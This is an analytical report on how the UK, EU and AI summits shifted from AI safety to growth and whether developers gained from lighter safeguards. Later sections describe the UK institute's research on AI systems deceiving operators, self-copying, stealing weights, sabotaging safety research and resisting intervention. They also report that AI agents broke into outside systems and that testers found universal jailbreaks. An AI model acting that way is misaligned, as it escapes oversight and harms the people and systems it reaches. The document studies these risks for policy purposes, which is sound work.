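# How governments outside the United States moved from AI safety to innovation, and whether they reward developers for lighter safeguards

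## How to tell a retreat from a reward

Since 2023 governments have been working out what to ask of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The first international summit on the subject, at Bletchley Park in England, was about safety. Between early 2025 and mid-2026 the British government, European Union institutions and several other governments talked less about safety and more about growth, security and competitiveness, and some dropped or postponed planned rules. Some governments partly reversed this change after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026.

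That history raises two questions that people often confuse. One is whether these governments retreated, meaning that they now ask less of AI companies, or only changed their vocabulary. The other is whether any company benefited from doing less to prevent harm. The questions are separate because a government can retreat without rewarding anyone, or reward a careless company without changing any law.

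In the United States, President Trump made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy in 2025 (White House, *Executive Order 14179*, 2025). In June 2026, he ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for seeing powerful models before release, and ruled out reading the order as a basis for compulsory licences (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Members of Congress, meanwhile, were still drafting bills on frontier AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

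### Duties and promises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this year will soon be ordinary. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Safeguards are whatever a developer does to prevent harm from its models. It can test them before release, train them to refuse certain requests, limit who may use them, protect them from theft, monitor what customers do with them, and delay or cancel a release.

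Much of what developers have promised on this subject dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same name (2024). The signatories promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

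That promise is strong but voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others. The signatories also wrote that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain any change publicly, so a developer that loosens its approach and publishes its reasons has arguably kept its word. Under a legal duty, someone other than the developer sets the minimum, and a breach has consequences.

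The line between the two is less clear than this suggests. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), which discusses the American accord, points out that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Still, where no statute applies, each developer largely chooses its own level of care, and their choices differ, so it makes sense to ask which developers a policy favours.

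### One risk, three descriptions

Governments describe AI risk in roughly three ways. In a hypothetical case, a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a city's water supply.

- **Safety framing.** The model might break into the waterworks by itself while doing some unrelated job. The developer should have to show that it stays within its limits before anybody uses it.
- **Security framing.** A hostile state or a criminal gang might use the model to attack the waterworks. Government experts should test it, and the utility should strengthen its defences.
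- **Competitiveness framing.** Cities will not buy AI that they distrust, and a domestic company that learns to find such flaws first can sell the repair abroad. The country should attract that company with investment and simple rules.

The three descriptions involve the same model and the same water, but a different party has to act in each. The developer has to act in the first, the state and the utility in the second, and the government, as a host to business, in the third.

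Real documents mix security, safety and economic framing. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests only security, but the government used all three framings to explain the decision. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee about the change. Most of his letter (Kyle, 2025) uses security framing, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Near the end, Kyle turned to safety, citing a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" and adding that the country must not ignore them. The UK government's press release on the same decision added the economic case that public confidence leads people to use AI, which in turn brings growth.

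### Four questions for every government

A government can change its words without changing anything else. The clearest example comes from the United States, where President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. Arnold & Porter observed that the order changed no statute and put no obligation on private parties.

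A government can also change its laws without changing its capacity to check compliance, or the reverse. Capacity means people who know how to test a model, money to pay them, access to models (preferably before release), and legal powers to demand documents or impose fines. Without it, a government that imposes a duty has to rely on developers' honesty. If it has the capacity but has imposed no duty, it needs their consent. Kyle's letter changed both the government's language and its capacity. He gave the institute a new criminal misuse team and told it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, but he put no new duty on any developer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes how the EU postponed some duties while enlarging the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises the most capable models. It did so through the AI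 Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

The same four questions therefore apply to each case, and the answers describe the position on 4 December 2026.

1. Did the words change?
2. Did the duties on frontier developers change?
3. Did the state's capacity to check those developers change?
4. Did any developer gain by having lighter safeguards?

Postponing or abandoning an AI rule does not always change a frontier developer's duties. Many AI rules apply to a particular use, such as sorting job applications, and bind whoever supplies a system for that use. Postponing them may matter a great deal to job applicants without changing the developer's duties as a maker of general-purpose models. Developers' duties also stay the same when ministers promise a law and never introduce it, although any company that prepared for the law has learned that it did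 not need to.

The question about gain is the hardest to answer. When a company with weak safeguards wins something, the answer depends on whether a similar company with stronger safeguards would have won it too, and frontier developers differ in so many ways that a good match is rare. The best evidence is usually a written condition, such as a contract term, a grant criterion, or an exemption with a stated scope.

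### What a postponement is worth

Relief is any measure that removes, weakens or postpones a legal duty. A reward for lighter safeguards is a benefit that goes to a developer with lighter safeguards but not to an otherwise similar developer with stricter ones. Relief can be identified by reading the law, but identifying a reward requires comparing two such developers.

The amounts in this example are invented. Developers S (strict) and L (light) sell similar models. S spends 40 million a year on safeguards and L spends 10 million. Parliament passes a law that would require both to spend 40 million, then postpones it by 16 months.

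| | S (strict) | L (light) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending by choice | 40 million | 10 million |
| Yearly spending under the law | 40 million | 40 million |
| Extra yearly cost of the law | 0 | 30 million |
| Saving from a delay of 16 months | 0 | 40 million |

The last line is 30 million multiplied by 16/12. The postponement applies to everyone on equal terms, and the officials who drafted it may never have thought about either company. But L is still 40 million better off while S gets nothing, so the relief works as a reward even if nobody intended one.

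Not all regulatory relief favours developers with lighter safeguards. Suppose the government scraps a form that costs each of two developers 1 million a year to fill in. Both save the same amount, so the gap between their costs doesn't change. Relief favours the developer with lighter safeguards only to the extent that the stricter one was already doing what the law would have required.

The size of the reward also depends on the baseline. Compared with the period before the law, the delay changes nothing, since L spent less than S then and still does. The figure of 40 million applies only when the delay is compared with the law as passed. That baseline seems right once a statute has a start date, because both companies will have planned around it. It is much harder to justify for a bill that ministers only talked about.

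The example leaves out any money S may earn from its safeguards, if customers trust it more or its models cause fewer expensive accidents. It also leaves out how S might react to the delay. If S cuts its spending to L's level for the same 16 months, it saves 40 million too. The delay therefore rewards L for staying as it is and lets S save the same amount by becoming more like L. Whether real developers have made such cuts is a separate factual question.

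The 16-month delay in the example is real, though the sums of money are invented. The AI Omnibus moved the duties on many stand-alone high-risk systems (AI that the Act regulates strictly because of its use, for instance in employment or credit) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported. Critics of the delay made nearly the same argument as the one in the example, but theirs also involved an exemption in the Act. Systems already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless their makers significantly modify them. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who saw an incentive to release the riskier systems early, since those carry the most obligations. In the example, L would then save 40 million during the delay and another 30 million for every later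 year in which it didn't significantly modify its product. Lagodinsky was speaking in the spring of 2026, before the amendment became law, so he was forecasting the effect of incentives, not reporting what companies had done.

A penalty is a cost that a government puts on a developer because of its safeguards. Usually one expects it to fall on L, as a fine for example. It can fall on S as well, and public contracts show how. Imagine a ministry with 100 million to spend on a model:

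- It opens the contract to both developers and says nothing about safeguards. Neither gains from the terms, though L's lower costs may let it bid less.
- It requires outside testing. S already pays for such tests, and L must start paying or stay out. The contract rewards stricter safeguards.
- It requires the supplier to lift its limits on use, say a ban on using the model for surveillance. L has no such limit and signs. S must drop a safeguard or lose 100 million.

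Only the last of these has terms that reward lighter safeguards, and for S those terms also penalize strict ones. This reward requires no change in any statute, so someone who looked only at legislation would miss it.

### Two readings of the shift

Critics hold that governments gave up protection in exchange for investment. An article in the trade publication Computing, *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, described the British institute's change of name as support for the view that the country would seek growth through innovation unhampered by regulation. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* reported that before the 2026 Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley".

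*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who accept that regulation must harm competitiveness give up the tools with which they could steer innovation, and get none of the promised benefits in return. The paper relies partly on a 2013 review that found "fairly well established" evidence that stricter regulation leads to more innovation. However, the review was about environmental rules, and more innovation is not the same as more investment or a larger share of the world market, which is what ministers say they want. The review is evidence against the claim that rules always stifle invention, but it does not settle how a particular AI law would affect a particular economy.

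Defenders deny that there was an exchange. They say governments turned to risks that scientists can test and made unworkable rules workable. The point about testing has some merit, since researchers can set a model a hacking task and count how often it succeeds. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and build a scientific evidence base, while other parts of his department dealt with bias. He also told the UK Parliament, in a statement it published, that none of the government's plans for AI-led growth was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks". In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's lawmakers gave a more practical reason for their delay. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, so were the national authorities, and the burden was heavier than expected. The lawmakers wrote that they meant to ease the burden without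 reducing the level of protection.

Abhishek Singh, one of the organisers of the Delhi summit, defended the shift more bluntly. He told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" because in the previous two years "the worst has not come true". This is the weakest of the defenders' arguments, because two quiet years are little evidence about the risks of a technology whose abilities keep growing. He also made the remark only months before the break-ins of that summer.

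The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo fits neither camp. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the AI Act regulates too much and that the delay fixed almost nothing, since a company that lacked a usable standard in 2026 may still lack one when the new date arrives. She adds that unclear rules favour whoever has "enough lawyers, money and time" to find a way through them. That advantage comes from size, so a large company with excellent safeguards can benefit as easily as one with poor safeguards. This is why the definition of a reward includes the words "otherwise similar".

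If governments traded protection for investment, their testing bodies should stagnate and the postponed dates should slip again. If they were making rules workable, the testing bodies should gain staff and access, the missing standards should appear, and the duties should start on the new dates. Some of those dates are in late 2027 or later, so part of the dispute can't be settled yet. Knowing which explanation is right wouldn't tell us whether anybody received a reward. A government that cynically gave up protection might have treated S and L alike, and one that postponed a law only because the standards were late would still have saved L its 40 million.

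## The AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and published a joint declaration at each. Many governments signed all four declarations, which makes them useful for tracking changes in official wording. None of the declarations legally obliges developers to do anything. Developers made their own promises in separate documents, including one promise with a deadline.

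### Bletchley and Seoul

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its British hosts wanted to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand added its name almost a year later.

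The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or through "issues of control", where a model does something its makers never intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But they also supported "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and opened with a paragraph on opportunities, so the competitiveness framing was there from the start.

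On the second day, a smaller group went further by endorsing the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on working together to test models. The group comprised ten governments, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. China did not take part. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that under this arrangement government agencies would test new models before and after release. The arrangement was voluntary, but a testing body needs early access more than anything else, and none of the three later declarations mentions it.

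Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which made safety one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says these countries hoped to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers before the next summit, in France. The French summit's statement contains no such proposals.

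### A promise with a deadline

At Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

Most of these promises have no deadline. The exception is an undertaking to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the time of the French summit. According to the text in AGORA, each company was to name its thresholds, explain how it had chosen them and give examples of situations it would find intolerable. It was also to describe how it would reduce risks, what it would do if a model reached a threshold anyway, and what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders played in checking its work. A company could keep sensitive commercial details from the public,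 but it was still supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as its "home government", that of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the sixteen companies had its headquarters in Britain, which had helped to broker the deal.

Some supporters saw the commitments as a step towards law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

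The deadline fell on 10 February 2025. The research nonprofit METR kept a public list of who had published what, and the early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows frameworks from ten of the original sixteen:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI (a draft).
- **Published something narrower:** IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.
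- **Not published:** Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies signed up after Seoul. Magic had a framework when METR made its early list, and Nvidia produced one later. METR's updated list indicates that 01.AI and Minimax still had none in December 2025, and neither did the four original signatories that had not published one earlier.

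The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published frameworks. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. At the end of the year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%.

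Mistral's case is the most awkward because its home government, France, also hosted the summit that set the deadline. In their joint statement at that summit, governments wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and named no company. The commitments assigned nobody to check who had published, and they set no penalty. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, placed Mistral last and also gave failing grades to xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

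### Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its organisers had consulted hundreds of companies and civil society groups. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reported that people did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI, and that the organisers hoped to move the subject "from science fiction to reality".

The result was a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy with the names of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Most of the statement deals with energy, jobs, the digital divide and AI in the public interest. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated information. The statement contains no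 new promises from developers about severe risks.

The statement got less attention than the investment announcements. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa described the summit as a contest over who could fund computing power and get AI into industry. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, and the European Commission had its own investment plan, InvestAI. US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperation with China. He also spoke of "hand-wringing about safety", which Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes in its account of the following summit.

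The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. CEPA gives their reasons together: the statement would slow innovation, and it did not do enough on security. These complaints are nearly opposite. The British government publicly made the second kind. A spokesperson said at the time that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

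Britain's complaint about the Paris statement was accurate, and taken at face value it suggests a government still concerned about danger. The Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of risk. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions neither, and it doesn't mention losing control of a model. The exclusion of military uses doesn't explain Britain's objection. A footnote in the French presidency's release of the text limits it to civil uses of AI, but describes this as the approach of the earlier summits, which Britain had willingly signed up to.

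Still, the British complaint was about national security, not accidents or loss of control. It fits the security framing the government adopted the same month, when it renamed its institute. Britain's actions a year later make it easier to judge whether this was the real reason.

### New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in a developing country. India opened it to the public, and 300,000 people came. Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The hosts' stated principle was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and they wanted the benefits of AI to reach countries that do not build it.

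The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The total varies slightly with the date, from 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in later accounts. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

The declaration has seven themes, from workers' skills to energy efficiency, and under each the signatories acknowledged a voluntary scheme, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook for training workers. In two paragraphs on security, they recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. They did not mention the Seoul commitments.

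Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under one of them, developers and Indian firms will together produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Governments could use such evidence, but it concerns the effects of models already in use, whereas the companies in Seoul had promised to withhold a dangerous model. Commentators have sometimes confused the commitments with the summit's declaration. *Building Momentum*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, credits the declaration with an emphasis on usage data and multilingual models, though the declaration mentions neither.

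The United States refused the Paris statement but accepted the Delhi declaration, which seems to have fit its policy and commercial aims better. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Delhi summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". The Paris statement uses the word "governance" five times, and its signatories also backed a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. The Delhi declaration never uses the word, but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Kratsios had also come to sell American chips, cloud services and models to countries that wanted more control over their own AI, and a declaration about wider access suited that offer well. Brookings read the American endorsement as a sign that the administration might be open to non-binding cooperation.

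Britain's endorsement of the Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. One of those reasons was a lack of attention to national security, and the Delhi text has the same fault. It uses the word "security" twice but contains nothing on hostile states, weapons or cyber-attacks. Perhaps the British government thought a text with so little content was harmless to sign, or had objected more to the Paris text's vagueness on governance than to its neglect of security. Britain also took the same side as the United States both times, as it would if it were following Washington, but two decisions are too few to show that it was.

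### Counting the words

Bologa claimed that the Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety", while the Bletchley declaration uses both repeatedly. The table gives word counts for the four declarations to test this claim. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories. They include compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation" but not "cybersecurity".

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
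|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, besides the EU | 28 | 10 | 58 | 87 |
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 795 | 890 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "security" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "growth" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

She is right. The Delhi text doesn't even contain the adjective "safe", which the other three use. She slightly misquotes the declaration on security, though. Her version is "potential security aspects remain important", but the signatories wrote only that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important, which is a weaker claim.

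In the summit declarations, use of the word "risk" fell at Seoul, and use of "safety" fell later, in Paris. Seoul's declaration is much shorter than Bletchley's, but "safety" appears in it slightly more often per thousand words (about 12 times, against 11), while "risk" appears much less often (6 times, against 16). So governments at Seoul still used "safety" as a goal and as the name of a field, but they wrote much less about what might go wrong.

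The words "innovation" and "growth" appear about as often in the later summit texts as in the earlier ones, so these texts give little support to the simple account in which governments swapped safety for growth. Security did not replace safety either. The more noticeable addition is "access", which appears six times in the Delhi declaration and never as a separate word in the other three texts.

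Such word counts are limited evidence. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley text refers to food security. Counting one declaration per summit also understates how much the Seoul summit focused on danger, since the commitments companies made the same day are almost entirely about it. Counting nouns also misses differences in the verbs, such as the Bletchley signatories writing four times that they "resolve" to do something, while those in Delhi mostly "take note".

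The signatories differ a lot between texts, which could also explain the change in wording. But Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU signed all four, accepting 18 mentions of risk in 2023 and none in 2026. They were willing to leave risk out of a joint text, but they may not have wanted to, and they may still have been dealing with it at home.

### Did the agenda narrow or widen?

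There is a reasonable defence of the later summits. Most countries have no frontier developer and little computing power, and they worry more immediately about being shut out. Brookings attributed the shift towards spreading AI to this concern, saying that much of the world wants access to AI and fears that cost, regulation or systems made for somebody else will prevent it. The lists of signatories partly support this, since three African countries signed at Bletchley and twelve endorsed the Delhi declaration. A summit whose participants mostly buy or borrow AI will naturally spend less time on the duties of the few companies that build it.

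That explains why governments added access to the agenda, but not why they removed risk. The Bletchley declaration covered the digital divide, developing countries and the UN's development goals as well as catastrophic harm, and the Delhi declaration is some 250 words shorter, so there was room for both. Countries without developers also have reason to care whether the models they import are dangerous, arguably more than other countries do, because they are less able to test them. More likely, governments dropped risk because a text acceptable to the United States, China, Russia and Iran has to leave out most things they might disagree about.

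Defenders can also point to work that continued outside the declarations. Bengio and a panel of international experts still produce the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the science on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Britain published a new edition shortly before the Delhi summit, and Bengio presented it there. According to Brookings, it covers testing methods, thresholds for dangerous abilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model has a certain ability. These topics are much closer to the concerns of Bletchley than anything in the Delhi declaration.

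The network of safety institutes has lasted too. Governments agreed at Seoul to encourage cooperation between their institutes on the science of AI safety. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings found in March 2026 that the network was still going. The Hiroshima Process, under which the G7 countries ask developers to follow a voluntary code of conduct, was still going as well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects developers' reports on how they follow the code, and was working on a second version of its questions.

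These bodies maintain knowledge about risk and, in some cases, the ability to test for it. They put much less pressure on developers than a summit could, because heads of government do not attend and companies have less to gain from being seen there.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and CEPA says the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Partnership on AI has said it will track the commitments governments and companies made at all the earlier summits, and it planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. If it continues this work, Geneva would be the first summit to open with a public account of what each government and company had done about its commitments. It will also be the first summit since AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. If the Geneva declaration still omits the word "risk", the partial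 return to safety after those break-ins will not have reached the summits.

### The four questions

The wording of the summits' joint statements changed more completely than that of most national policies. By February 2026, governments had stopped mentioning risk in the joint statement, although none had to renounce anything it signed in 2023.

The summits produced promises rather than duties for frontier developers, and those promises weakened. When the deadline for the safety frameworks passed, the governments in Paris did not set a new one in their statement, and those in Delhi did not mention the frameworks. Bengio and Hendrycks had expected the commitments to lead to regulation, but whether they did depended on each national government.

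The first two summits helped build capacity to test models. Bletchley produced an agreement in principle that governments would test models before release, and Seoul linked the institutes that would do the testing. The two later declarations did not withdraw any of this, but they will have added to it only if the Trusted AI Commons grows into something that testers use.

None of the four declarations makes a benefit conditional on lighter safeguards. The Seoul commitments came closest to rewarding them, because the British government announced all sixteen signatories in the same press release. Mistral and Anthropic therefore got the same publicity, but only Anthropic had published a framework by the deadline. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through". Companies that missed the deadline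 probably saved little, since a vague document takes little work to write, and bad grades offset some of their gain. A company would save more by skipping the testing and security that the framework was supposed to describe, and publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company carried out either.

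## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British government was renaming its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier AI, the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said that its work would stay the same. If he was wrong, Britain gave up some of its work on the dangers that governments had discussed at the Bletchley summit, which it had hosted.

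### The remit of 2023

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had spent four months assembling a team of testers. Its founding paper was DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Officials expected early tests to cover four areas:

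- **Dual-use capabilities.** These are skills that help attackers as well as honest users, for instance in hacking, chemistry or biology.
- **Societal impacts.** The examples included manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and discrimination.
- **System safety and security.** Testers would attack a model's safeguards to see whether they held.
- **Loss of control.** Testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, make copies of itself or resist attempts to intervene.

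The officials wrote that both "AI safety and security are in scope." They also said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any model safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the same broad remit to the public, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

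### What Kyle announced

The title of the UK government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presents security as a means to growth. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

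Kyle said in the release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". In a statement to Parliament ten days later, he said the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from its launch, said its focus had been on security from the start. Looking back on 2025, however, the institute described at least a small change in its remit, writing that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name".

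The government was also inconsistent about loss of human control over AI. The press release doesn't mention it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and focused on present crimes, such as a deepfake video call that cost its victims $25 million. But he also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". His letter to the House of Commons science committee ten days later raised the same risk. The committee had reason to think Britain was still interested in the subject, though anyone who read only the press release could fairly conclude otherwise.

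### Testing the claim that nothing changed

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, less than three months after the announcement. The table compares that agenda with the founding paper.

| | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Hacking, chemical and biological science, disinformation, weapons | Hacking, dual-use science, and crime as a separate area |
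| Loss of control | One of four areas for tests | A team on autonomous systems and another on control |
| Alignment | No heading of its own, but research on "novel approaches to safer AI systems" | A research area of its own |
| Societal effects | Manipulation, psychological harm, democracy, privacy | Human influence, and "societal resilience" as a new activity |
| Bias and discrimination | Named under societal impacts | Not a research area |

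Bias is the one subject that was clearly dropped from the institute's remit in the renaming. Kyle was wrong to suggest that it had never been among the institute's priorities, since the founders had put it in writing, but he was closer to the truth about the work the staff had done. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts going back to February 2024, has none from before the renaming with bias in its title or summary. The first technical results, from May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the abilities of agents and the strength of safeguards. So the government dropped a promise that the institute had apparently done little to keep. Kyle pointed to two other efforts on bias in his department: a competition for technical fixes and a programme on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their suppliers claim). He described neither as a way to test frontier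 models before release.

By contrast, the institute's work on loss of control was far removed from ordinary policing and counter-terrorism. It was split into alignment research, which tries to make an AI system that doesn't attempt anything harmful, and control research, which tests whether monitoring and restrictions would stop the system if alignment had failed. In the agenda, the control researchers planned to test defences against four kinds of misbehaviour by an AI working inside a developer's own offices: stealing model weights, stealing other secrets, running unauthorised copies of itself, and sabotaging safety research. The alignment researchers aimed to ensure that AI systems stay honest up to and beyond the point where they surpass people.

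The institute's published work followed the plan. Every post that it files under "Control" dates from April 2025 or later. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for alignment research from a fund that had reached £27 million, including partners' money. The government still acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI. In March 2026, several months before AI agents broke into outside systems, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan accepted in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that many experts took this possibility seriously, and said that AISI was researching it.

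Research on social effects also continued. The new "societal resilience" team set out to track people's over-reliance on AI, changes in the labour market and instability that might arise when many AI agents interact. Other researchers studied whether chatbots misinform voters, a topic very close to the "misinformation" that the government had promised in 2023 to study.

The criminal misuse team was the most visible addition. Its researchers and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes, some openly harmful and some ambiguous. They expanded the set by rewording or repeating requests, then gave it to various models. Another AI model sorted the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. If a high share of a model's replies gave substantial help, its refusal training was probably weak, and the institute could report this to the developer. The researchers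 admitted that the test was crude because it used only text, allowed one question at a time and measured whether a model would comply, not whether its advice would help a criminal.

This evidence suggests that Britain kept working on AI safety after it dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. It doesn't show how the institute divides its staff among these subjects, since a body could publish a good deal on control while moving most of its people to cybercrime.

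### What the tests have found

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first general survey of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers set models hacking tasks and rated each task by the experience a person would need to do it. An apprentice-level task needs less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically needs ten years or more. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around half in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task.

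For the survey, testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined.

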